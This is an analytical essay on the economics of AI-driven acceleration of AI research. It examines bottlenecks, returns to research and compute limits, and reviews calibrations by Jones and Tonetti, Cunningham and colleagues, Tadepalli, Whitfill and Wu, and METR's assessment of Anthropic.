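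If machines become 1 per cent more productive, progress speeds up by 1 per cent multiplied by their share of research spending. That share is about a third in rich countries, so progress speeds up by about a third of 1 per cent. Large improvements have diminishing returns, so they bring less than this rule suggests. Even if machines became infinitely productive at everything they do now, progress would be only 2.25 times as fast. Their tasks would cost nothing, so a laboratory could spend its whole budget on people and buy 1.5 times as much human work. Output would rise by another factor of 1.5 because the machines' tasks would no longer limit it.

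Even that overstates what AI could do, since the non-labour third includes buildings, electricity, microscopes and particle accelerators. If AI did only half of the non-labour tasks, infinite intelligence would speed up progress by a factor of 1.44.

Much larger gains are possible when AI takes over tasks that people now do. If AI is infinitely good at every task it performs, the maximum speed-up is 1/(⅔ × s)², where s is the share of today's human tasks that people still do.

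| Share of human research tasks that AI takes over | Maximum speed-up of progress |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 80% | 56 times |
| 90% | 225 times |

The range of research tasks AI can do therefore matters more than how well it does any one of them. Benjamin Jones calls AI transformative if it makes progress ten times as fast. At this elasticity, that is impossible until AI has taken over roughly half of human research tasks. If it had taken over 60 per cent, machines would have to be about 100 times as productive as they are now, and at 80 per cent about 10 times. Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would not reach that speed if most human research tasks had to happen outside the computer.

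The evidence for an elasticity of 0.5 is suggestive. In 2019, Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones estimated the elasticity for hundreds of scientific and technical fields. It was below 1 in every field and about 0.5 in the typical one. But they measured the effect of varying the people in a research team, and the same number may not apply when machines vary. In computing, Amdahl's law also gives 0.5, because the speed of a whole system is a harmonic average of the speeds of its parts.

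Bottlenecks also appear in everyday research. Benjamin Jones remarks that a matrix calculation his computer finishes in a minute would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics hasn't sped up nearly as much. AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, made one step of drug design radically faster without speeding up the whole process much. These cases are good evidence about tools that do one thing, but weaker evidence about an AI system that can move on to the next task.

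He concedes that superintelligence could multiply progress enormously in fields where thinking is nearly all of the work, such as pure mathematics and software design. Drug development and particle physics, which depend on experiments, might speed up only modestly. AI research has features of both, because its product is software but researchers find out what works by running experiments on scarce chips.

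He describes a "double bottleneck" in the economy as a whole, in which slow tasks hold back each field of research and the slow fields hold back the economy. He still allows for large gains from AI over the long run. If it raised productivity growth from 1.8 to 2.6 per cent a year, people would be about fifty times as well off after 150 years as they are today.

### Ideas that get harder to find

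The historical argument does not depend on limits to what AI can do. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom and colleagues, 2020), which Cunningham and colleagues cite, provides evidence that steady progress takes an ever-larger research effort. The American economy has grown at about 2 per cent a year for 150 years, even as electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet arrived. Charles Jones suggests that these inventions may have kept growth from slowing, and that AI may only do the same for a while longer.

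Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti use research exponents from this study in their model of growth through automation. In the notation of the Jones equation, λ is 1 and β is 3. Each time the stock of ideas doubles, keeping it growing at the same rate takes 2³, or eight, times as much research. These exponents give an r of one-third, far below all of Epoch AI's central estimates for software.

However, progress can accelerate even while ideas get harder to find, as in the earlier case with r = 2. Davidson and colleagues' 13 per cent threshold for explosive growth also draws on the same study. The study is strong evidence against expecting better ideas alone to cause explosive growth across the whole economy, but it doesn't settle what would happen in software.

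### Weak links in the whole economy

In his review *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) accepts that automating intelligence could speed up growth, but argues that the large gains won't come until machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links. He compares this to computing, where machines invert matrices at great speed but someone still has to decide which matrix to invert. People now have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s, he writes, but they aren't 100 million times more productive.

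The model behind this view is in Jones and Tonetti (2026), *Past Automation and Future A.I.* They first measure how much automation has contributed to growth in the United States. On tasks that machines perform, productivity has risen at least 3 percentage points a year faster than human productivity on human tasks, so the economy gains by moving tasks from people to machines. If machines had gone on improving after 1950 but had taken over no new tasks, at least 87 per cent of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would have disappeared. (Total factor productivity is the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital don't explain.)

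They also ask what would happen if AI became infinitely good at a fixed set of tasks. Software is about 2 per cent of American GDP. With an elasticity of 0.5, infinitely productive software would make the country about 2 per cent richer, and with their preferred value of 0.3, less than 1 per cent. They put cognitive work that AI might automate at a third of GDP. If AI did all of that work with infinite productivity, output would rise by just under a fifth at an elasticity of 0.3, by half at 0.5, and to 3.4 times its present level at 0.75. These are one-off gains with everything else unchanged, so they leave out any new ideas AI might produce.

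The simulations add those ideas. Automation produces more ideas, the ideas improve machines, and better machines take over more tasks in both production and research. Jones and Tonetti run the model once with machines improving as they have across American business since 1950, and once with all machines improving as quickly as in the computer industry. The table gives the baseline results from their March 2026 version. In the baseline case, the share of tasks done by people shrinks towards zero but never reaches it.

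| | Like American business since 1950 | Like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly productivity growth of machines, above that of people | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Economic growth at the start | 2% a year | 4.2% a year |
| Economic growth later | 2.5% a year in 2075 | nearly 10% a year in 2040 |
| Strength of the feedback loop (explosive above 1) | 0.95 | 2.06 |
| Long run | about 19% a year | infinite income around 2060 |

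In the first column, average income in 2060 is only 13 per cent higher than it would be if growth stayed constant. Jones and Tonetti also vary whether automation is ever complete. If a small share of tasks can never be automated, growth eventually falls towards half a per cent a year, the rate at which people improve at those tasks. If machines take over every task at a finite date, growth explodes. The paths in the first column look the same for the next 75 years in both cases, so decades of slow growth would not rule out an explosion later.

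The leading sceptical model therefore includes an explosion. In a talk in May 2026, Charles Jones summed up his view as "Growth could indeed explode — but slowly!" He adds that weak links may delay the benefits of AI without delaying the harms, since damage to a single link can break the chain.

These numbers are uncertain. The first calibration puts the strength of the feedback loop at 0.95, just below the explosive threshold of 1. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT how many tasks machines had taken over in each period, a measurement they call heroic. If the true rate of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, their minimum estimate of the machines' yearly advantage in American business falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. They label the paper preliminary, and between March and May the growth projected for 2040 in the run based on the computer industry rose from nearly 10 per cent to 13 per cent.

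### How fast the remaining tasks fall

The main reply is that a bottleneck lasts only until the limiting task can be automated. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post about Jones and Tonetti's work, argues that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. The blogger expects robots to match a typical person at general work around the end of the decade and economic growth to reach at least 30 per cent a year by 2040. He thinks he and Charles Jones disagree almost entirely because they expect such robots at different times.

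We can test this reply with Benjamin Jones's formula. Suppose AI takes over a constant fraction of the remaining human research tasks each year and is infinitely good at the tasks it takes over. The first two rates below are the starting rates in Jones and Tonetti's two simulations, though they measured them for production in general. The other two are hypothetical.

| Remaining tasks taken over each year | Years until half are gone (maximum speed-up 9 times) | Years until 90% are gone (maximum speed-up 225 times) |
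|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (American business) | 40 | 134 |
| 4% (computer industry) | 17 | 56 |
| 20% | 3 | 10 |
| 50% | 1 | 3 |

With an elasticity of 0.3 instead of 0.5, the maximum in the last column would be 48 times instead of 225, which is still a huge acceleration. The elasticity affects how high the maximum is at any moment, but the rate of automation determines whether it rises within a few years or after a century. The reply is right about this, and Davidson and colleagues reached the same conclusion.

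Whether it will is much less certain. Bayesian Investor notes that Jones and Tonetti's data series end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from general-purpose AI. For the recent pace, he cites METR, an organisation that measures the length of the tasks AI systems can complete. Those measurements cover work on computers, and he gives little argument for extending them to physical work. Charles Jones's counterexample is the self-driving car, which is still spreading gradually more than twenty years after DARPA, the American defence research agency, held its 2005 driverless race.

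The effect of a bottleneck also depends on whether AI research needs the task. Jones and Tonetti expect that for several decades people will still comfort confused patients at night, rewire old buildings and run kindergartens. Those tasks can hold back GDP without holding back AI research, which needs none of them directly. In a post about Baumol's cost disease, Coey (2025) similarly argues that slow total growth is compatible with radical change across broad sectors and large gains in living standards.

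The reply is weakest against bottlenecks that aren't human tasks. Cunningham and colleagues list several possible bottlenecks in AI research: human labour, data, and computing power for experiments, for training and for running AI researchers. Automation can remove only the human labour bottleneck. Bayesian Investor himself expects limits such as energy to restrain growth after 2030. If the stock of chips is fixed and the elasticity between labour and experiments is 0.5, the twofold ceiling in the equal-weights example still applies after AI has taken over every human task. The ceiling would rise if better algorithms reduced the computing power each experiment needs, as Eth and Davidson expect.

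## How strong the feedback loop is now

Advocates and sceptics differ in their forecasts of how soon AI will take over the tasks that now limit research. They also disagree about how much AI already speeds up its own development, which researchers can try to measure. The calculations published in 2026 suggest the feedback loop is probably still too weak to sustain an acceleration but is getting stronger. Most of the data that could confirm this belong to the AI companies.

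### Estimating r from past research

Like Eth and Davidson, economists estimate r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. This method works only when progress is roughly steady. It becomes unreliable once AI starts to change the pace of research, which is when people most want to know r.

In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) reviewed ways of making such estimates and found an r of 0.83 for computer chess, with a standard error of 0.15. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, converts this to an interval of 0.53 to 1.12, so r for chess was probably, but not certainly, below 1. The estimate is now mostly of historical interest, because human programmers did that research and a chess program can't work on its successor. For language models, Tadepalli cites a 2025 estimate by Ho and Whitfill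 of 1.89, with a range of 1.07 to 3.21. If that were right, and if AI could do all the research, software progress would accelerate.

Estimates of r also depend on what counts as research effort. Many include only people. Cunningham and colleagues also include the computing power used for experiments and for running AI researchers, and weight the growth of each input by its share of research spending. They reason that a company trying to get the most from its budget will spend on each input until another dollar buys the same progress whichever input it goes to. An input's share of spending then equals the percentage by which research effort rises when that input grows by 1 per cent.

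The choice makes a large difference to r. Suppose efficiency triples each year while the number of researchers doubles. If only people are counted, r is ln 3/ln 2, or 1.58. Now suppose computing power is counted too, and that it takes two-thirds of the budget, with salaries taking the rest. If computing power grows 3.3-fold a year, about as fast as the world's stock of AI chips has been growing, r falls to 1.07.

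### A calibration below the threshold

AI does only part of the research today, so r alone isn't enough to tell whether progress is accelerating by itself. Cunningham and colleagues multiply r by how much a gain in efficiency improves AI's capabilities, and by how much more research gets done when capabilities improve. Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product is above 1.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single score. The calibration, published in September 2026, has four steps.

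| Step | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Return to research, r | 1 | Efficiency and research effort each triple every year |
| Response of capability to efficiency | 6.5 | The relation between index scores and training compute |
| Extra research effort needed per index point | 15% | 1/(1 × 6.5) |
| Extra research effort observed per index point | 9% | A fourfold gain in productivity over 16 points |

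The calculation of r, the return to research, uses a 2024 estimate that the computing power needed for a given result in pretraining, the main stage of training a language model, falls by two-thirds each year. Staff and computing power for experiments have grown at roughly the same rate. Cunningham and colleagues leave out the growth in AI labour, partly because they don't know how much the companies spend on it. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues say this means research effort is now growing much faster than they assume, which would lower r unless efficiency growth rose to match.

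The value of 6.5 means that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. Cunningham and colleagues take it from data on training compute, assuming that doubling the efficiency of algorithms improves a model as much as doubling the computing power. They consider it one of the better-measured numbers, but there is evidence that many algorithmic improvements help large models more than small ones. If so, efficiency and computing power would not be interchangeable.

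With these two values, each doubling of efficiency has to double research effort to keep progress from slowing, because at r = 1 the next doubling takes twice as much work. A rise of 15 per cent per point, compounded over 4.5 points, is just enough.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual rise by comparing Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. The newer model scores 16 points higher. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers, and an influential one by Becker and colleagues (2025) found that it slowed them down. By 2026, Anthropic staff surveyed for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview (the technical document published with the model) reported being about four times as productive with AI. A fourfold gain over 16 points is ln 4/16, or about 9 per cent per point. At that rate, doubling efficiency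 raises research effort only about 1.5 times, so the next doubling takes longer. The strength of the whole loop is 0.56, but it needs to be above 1.

The comparison is loose, since the survey was about one model and the index score is for another. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They also point out that making people more productive raises research effort by a smaller proportion, because people are only one of its inputs. In a note for METR, two of them, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, describe the calibration as "very loose and meant to be a first draft". They say the most uncertain link is the effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress, and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

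### How easily the verdict changes

Cunningham and colleagues list other estimates of efficiency growth, including one of tenfold a year. The table puts that figure, and a smaller gain in productivity, into their formula. Only the first row comes from their paper; the others are new calculations.

| Efficiency growth per year | Productivity gain over 16 points | Effort needed per point | Effort observed per point | Strength of the loop |
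|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | Fourfold | 15% | 9% | 0.56 |
| Threefold | Twofold | 15% | 4% | 0.28 |
| Tenfold | Fourfold | 7% | 9% | 1.18 |
| Tenfold | Twofold | 7% | 4% | 0.59 |

With tenfold growth and everything else unchanged, r rises to 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7 per cent, so the loop becomes strong enough. If the productivity gain was twofold, the loop is too weak in both cases.

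The third row is less worrying because tenfold annual growth in efficiency is hard to reconcile with the rest of the calibration. At 6.5, it would add 15 points a year from software alone. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, which would add another 9 or 10 points, for a total of about 25. But Anthropic's models gained only 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, over more than a year. A year after Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, the company's February 2026 risk report, which METR (2026) later reviewed, still covered only Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. So either efficiency grew more slowly than tenfold, or each gain in efficiency added fewer points than the calibration assumes, or Anthropic's training compute grew unusually slowly. Either of the first two would weaken the loop again.

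The 9 per cent figure is an average, which is the strongest reason to think the loop might already be past the threshold. If AI gave researchers almost no help over the first eight of those 16 points and the whole fourfold gain came with the last eight, the current figure would be 17 per cent, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect to increase, noting that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

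They also describe another way to estimate this link, without asking engineers how productive they feel. It treats better AI researchers as equivalent to more of them. Older studies imply that a one-point rise in the index is equivalent to having 15 to 30 per cent more AI researchers. Multiplying that percentage by the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers gives the percentage rise in total research effort.

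Reaching 15 per cent this way would be hard. Even if a point is equivalent to 30 per cent more AI researchers, companies would have to spend half their research budgets on running them. If it is equivalent to 15 per cent more, even the whole budget would fall just short. No company publishes the share it spends on running AI researchers, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is probably still low. If that share were 10 per cent, each point would raise research effort by only 1.5 to 3 per cent, and the loop would have to become five to ten times as strong to sustain itself.

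This calculation assumes that companies already divide their budgets in the best way, which is doubtful when spending on AI labour is changing so fast. It also combines results from two studies of different tasks and older models. Still, it suggests that the fourfold figure reported by staff overstates AI's contribution to research as a whole.

### Doing more tasks and doing them cheaply

Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, objects to measuring AI progress with a single number. In the standard equation, enough low-ability researchers can always replace a brilliant one. This implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

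Tadepalli's model instead uses two numbers, capability and efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much work a given amount of computing power produces on those tasks. The stock of chips and the number of human researchers stay fixed. Tasks are hard to substitute for one another, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.61.

An explosion then requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI becomes extremely productive at the tasks it can do, but the tasks that still need people limit overall progress, as in Baumol's cost disease. If only capability improves, AI can do more kinds of work, but the same chips must do all of it, so each task gets less computing power. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth because only they add AI workers.

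The conditions can be written as two returns to research, and both have to be above 1:

efficiency returns = growth of efficiency / growth of research effort

capability returns = rate at which the human-only share of tasks shrinks / ((1 − 0.61) × growth of research effort)

In Tadepalli's main calibration, efficiency grows at a continuous rate of 0.92 a year, or about 2.5-fold annually. Research effort, measured by the number of researchers, grows at 0.86. Dividing the first rate by the second gives efficiency returns of 1.07, just above the threshold and close to the value of 1 in the September calibration.

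Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has published a complete list of AI research tasks and which of them AI can do. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and an earlier study attributes 46 per cent of that growth to software. Tadepalli fits a curve to the lengths of METR's 96 test tasks, which vary widely, and finds that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the work that only people could do before. Together, these figures give capability returns of 3.45, well above the threshold.

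That result depends on a very high rate of automation. It implies that software progress alone lets AI take over about 69 per cent of the remaining human research work each year. The capability condition requires a rate of at least 29 per cent. The rates in Jones and Tonetti's simulations, 1.7 and 4 per cent a year, are far below that, but they describe production across the economy, including a great deal of physical work, so they probably understate the rate for AI research. METR's tasks may lead to an overestimate, because they have clear instructions and known human completion times, while a company's research also includes long, vague work that doesn't come in such units. Tadepalli's conclusion about capability is reliable only to the extent that METR's tasks resemble a company's research.

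All the inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli drew them at random from ranges meant to cover the published evidence and repeated this 200,000 times.

| Outcome | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold, so an explosion occurs | 49% |
| Only the capability condition holds | 37% |
| Only the efficiency condition holds | 7% |
| Neither holds | 7% |

The 49 per cent figure is the share of draws from ranges chosen to reflect disagreement between studies, and different ranges would change it. Tadepalli warns against reading it as the probability of an explosion. A firmer finding is that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, because it has the lower return in 80 per cent of draws.

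The rate of efficiency progress is also the largest source of uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model. Learning it exactly would remove 45 per cent of that uncertainty, whereas learning the other five inputs together would remove 24 per cent. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest.

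Tadepalli's rate is based on four estimates. The one closest to the quantity in the economic model comes from the prices of running open-weight models, which anyone can download. With the effect of cheaper hardware removed, the computing power needed to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science fell by a factor of 3.22 a year, with a wide 90 per cent interval of 1.54 to 6.75. Estimates from language-model pretraining and image recognition are somewhat lower. The lowest estimate includes only improvements that work equally well at every scale of computing power, which made training 9 per cent more efficient each year. Tenfold growth, the figure that reversed the result of the September calibration, is above the range Tadepalli uses.

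Tadepalli's result differs from the September calibration partly because the two concern different times. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop sustains itself at its present strength. Tadepalli asks whether it eventually would if capability and efficiency kept responding to research as they have in recent years. The loop could easily be too weak to sustain itself today but become strong enough later. Tadepalli also leaves out computing power for experiments, so the 49 per cent figure doesn't reflect what may be the most serious limit on a software-only explosion. And because the model assumes people keep some share of the tasks at every stage, it doesn't describe what would happen if AI took over all of them.

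### What the laboratories measure

The companies have better information about most of these quantities, but what they publish is hard to use in any of the equations. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), by Favaro and Clark, reports that the typical engineer at the company merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code without measuring their quality.

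Surveys produce lower figures, but they vary with who answers. Technical workers in METR's survey estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic's staff estimated four times. Under the September calibration, the first range corresponds to a loop at roughly a quarter of the necessary strength or less, and the second figure to one at just over half.

Tests of research skill avoid the problem of self-assessment. Cunningham and colleagues cite results from recent system cards in which models generally beat people at well-defined optimisation problems, even when the people had 8 to 40 hours. The same models rarely solved complex debugging problems. Anthropic also compared models' decisions about what to do next in AI research with those of human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview did better 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 per cent for the Claude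 models of 2025. These results are good evidence that AI is becoming more useful for research, but they don't show how much faster a company improves its models as a result.

Anthropic has also divided its work on model development into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI has automated each one. These ratings are close to the data required for Tadepalli's capability condition. But the company published only the totals, not the task list or individual ratings, so outsiders can't estimate from them how quickly the human-only share is shrinking.

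Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to release three kinds of data above all: how fast their algorithmic efficiency is growing, how they split research spending among people, data, experiments and AI labour, and what share of their technical advances comes from AI. The most informative study would give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, but it would be expensive. A cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

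### METR's study of Anthropic

The most direct measurement so far comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR's researchers spent about eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they examined data on training and computing power and the results of unreleased models, and interviewed staff.

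METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. It based this on benchmark scores from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's estimate that these scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

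METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, though Infobae reports that METR considers this number very uncertain. Most of AI's contribution came from assisting human researchers, but METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration.

Employees gave much higher figures in informal Slack polls. Those using the company's most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

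A rough calculation suggests that AI has made software progress about twice as fast, not 12 times. Suppose that software and computing power each supplied half of the old pace of progress, as Davidson and Houlden assume, and call that pace 1. The pace is now 1.9. If computing power still contributes 0.5, software contributes 1.4. AI accounts for 80 per cent of the extra 0.9, or 0.72, so without AI, software would contribute only 0.68, about half as much as it does now.

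That can be compared with the September threshold. Research effort has doubled if progress rises in proportion to it, and more than tripled if researchers duplicate one another's work as much as Davidson and Houlden's median λ of 0.6 implies. Anthropic's models were gaining at least 10 index points a year in the period the calibration covers. Spread over 10 points, the extra effort comes to between 7 and 12 per cent per point, close to but still below the 15 per cent that a self-sustaining acceleration needs. Anthropic's index may not have quite the same scale as Epoch's, and the top of METR's range would bring the result up to the threshold or past it. METR's findings therefore fit the view that the loop is getting stronger and doesn't yet sustain itself, but they give little confidence that it isn't already self-sustaining.

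The pace could also double without the acceleration being self-sustaining. Anthropic's chips and staff were not fixed during the year, and a one-time improvement in tools could double the pace without raising it any further. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt". Suppose training a model requires two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times cheaper reduces the total cost to 55 per cent of what it was. Even making it free would only halve the total, so the gain could never exceed a factor of two. Some algorithms also have natural limits. If a program already uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity, it can become at most twice as fast on that chip.

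### How far outsiders can check it

Estimates rose during the autumn as newer models entered the data. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before METR's report, put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. The card for Haiku 5.5 gave about 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic hasn't released. Mowshowitz concedes that, with public models alone, one could argue that there was a single jump when the Mythos models arrived and no lasting change in the rate of progress. The unreleased models make that reading hard to sustain, but outsiders can't test them.

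Mowshowitz thinks the findings, naively extrapolated, suggest that fully automated AI research could be less than a year away. He also notes that informed people had expected less. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities. Greenblatt's underestimate is a reason to take fast scenarios more seriously, but the extrapolation assumes that the pace will keep rising. One year in which the pace doubled isn't enough evidence to distinguish a temporary acceleration from the start of an explosion.

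METR also gave reasons its estimate might be too high. The index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, where AI has improved most. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster. But METR said that automating more of the research could speed up progress more than its figures suggest.

Readers have to take much of this on trust because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and, according to METR, redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which of them depended on missing material. But it wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were unsure about it.

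Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He accepted that leaving them out made METR's work harder to check. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

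Anthropic has interests on both sides of the question. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that the company planned to offer shares to the public later in November, and evidence of rapid progress might attract investors. The same evidence is awkward for Anthropic because its chief executive called in September for the industry to slow down. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, though AI companies give it access to their models. Although Anthropic was its host, METR wrote that the company's public risk report of August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

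METR saw no evidence of a serious shortage of algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the following 12 months. But it said it had no confidence in that conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks.

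## Limits from computing power and time

A company that automated its research would have far more researchers than any company has now, but its number of chips would still be fixed, and each new model would still take time to build. Either limit could slow or stop a software-only explosion even if r, the returns to research, is high. Outsiders have to study these limits with public data and theory.

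### How far researchers can replace chips

The effect of a chip shortage depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and experimental compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) was the first attempt to estimate this elasticity from the behaviour of AI companies.

Whitfill and Wu first work out what an explosion requires with a fixed stock of chips. If the elasticity is above 1, labour can replace chips, and r only has to exceed 1. If it is exactly 1, r shrinks in proportion to labour's weight in research. If it is below 1, chips cap total research effort, so progress can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. In that case a fixed team of human researchers could also produce an explosion, which they consider fairly implausible.

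Their data cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. The main estimates use 27 observations, each of one company in one year. The method assumes that companies keep their costs down. Computing power became much cheaper relative to pay over the decade, so if chips can easily replace people, companies should have started using far more compute per employee. Whitfill and Wu fitted the equation

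ln(research compute per employee) = σ · ln(pay / price of compute) + constant

where σ is the elasticity. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to pay. With σ = 2.58, a company would use about 380 times as much compute per employee, and its spending on compute would rise 38-fold relative to its wage bill. With σ = 0, it would use the same compute per employee as before, and its spending on compute would fall to a tenth relative to wages.

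The estimate was 2.58, which suggests that chips are not a serious bottleneck. But larger models may need larger experiments, so Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis with a different input, the number of experiments a company can run near the scale of its leading model. They define it as

experiments = x · (research compute / training compute)

where x measures how well researchers can extrapolate from small runs. A company with a third as much research compute as training compute could repeat only a third of its main training run. If it can learn what it needs from runs a thousandth of the size, x is 1,000 and it can do about 333 experiments.

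With this input, the estimated elasticity was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At an elasticity of zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The two results point in opposite directions because one is based on the price of a unit of compute and the other on the price of an experiment at the leading scale. Companies spent a growing share of their money on compute while each unit got cheaper, which suggests that they were replacing labour with chips. But models grew so quickly that the price of an experiment at the leading scale rose faster than wages, and companies that spend a growing share on something that is getting more expensive probably can't do without it.

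| Data | Elasticity with compute as the input | Elasticity with large experiments as the input |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results of these checks as qualitatively similar. That description is hard to accept for the 0.89 in the last row, which is below the threshold of 1 rather than above it, though only by about one standard error. The estimate from 2020 onwards has a standard error of 0.67, so it isn't clearly above 1 either.

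The data on research compute are the weakest, because companies don't publish them. The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year. This makes the number of large experiments constant by assumption, which they warn could make the second estimate badly wrong. A different but stable ratio wouldn't change the estimates, but both could be wrong if the ratio changed over time. The 2024 figure is also disputed. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, cite a later estimate that OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research and development compute that year for experiments and only 10 per cent for final training runs. They call the findings on substitution inconclusive.

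Whitfill and Wu give one argument for each version. The version with compute as the input rests on better data. But if it were right, adding training compute to the regression shouldn't have changed the estimate, and it did. This second argument is weaker than it looks, because research compute in these data is training compute divided by three, so the added variable is already part of what the regression is meant to explain. The estimate was therefore likely to change a lot whichever version is right.

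Even an elasticity of exactly 1 might prevent an explosion. Ho and Whitfill, in their 2025 essay *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate that compute accounts for about two-thirds of AI companies' research spending. Labour's weight is then one-third, so they divide all their estimates of r by three. This brings every central estimate below 1, including the one for language models, which falls from 1.89 to 0.63. Davidson and Houlden's simulation for Forethought also holds experimental compute constant but gives labour a weight of one-half. With a weight of one-third and the same λ and β, their median r would fall from 1.2 to 0.8.

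Eth and Davidson expect better algorithms to ease the shortage by reducing the computing power each experiment needs. In Whitfill and Wu's second version this doesn't help, because the algorithms that make experiments more efficient also make the leading model more powerful, and researchers still have to test ideas at its scale. Better extrapolation from small runs would help, but Whitfill and Wu treat x as fixed, which amounts to assuming that AI researchers are no better at it than people. If AI could draw the same conclusions from runs a tenth of the size, a company could do ten times as many experiments with the same chips.

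### Improvements that need larger models

Chips could also limit progress if the best new algorithms are only useful in very large training runs. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that algorithmic progress has depended heavily on scale. Cunningham and colleagues report that the paper estimated pretraining progress at about 2.5-fold a year at the scale of leading models, but only 1.5-fold at small scale.

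Economists usually assume that capability is algorithmic efficiency multiplied by training compute, or C = A · T. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with an extreme alternative:

C = min(A, T) · T

In the alternative model, better algorithms help only as far as there is enough compute to use them. Let algorithm quality A and compute T both start at 1. If automated research raises A a thousandfold while T stays fixed, capability C rises a thousandfold in the usual model and not at all in the alternative. If T then grows tenfold, C rises a hundredfold in the alternative, because the company has ten times the compute and can also use better algorithms than before. An economist who measured algorithmic progress as C/T would credit the algorithms with a tenfold gain that depended on buying more chips.

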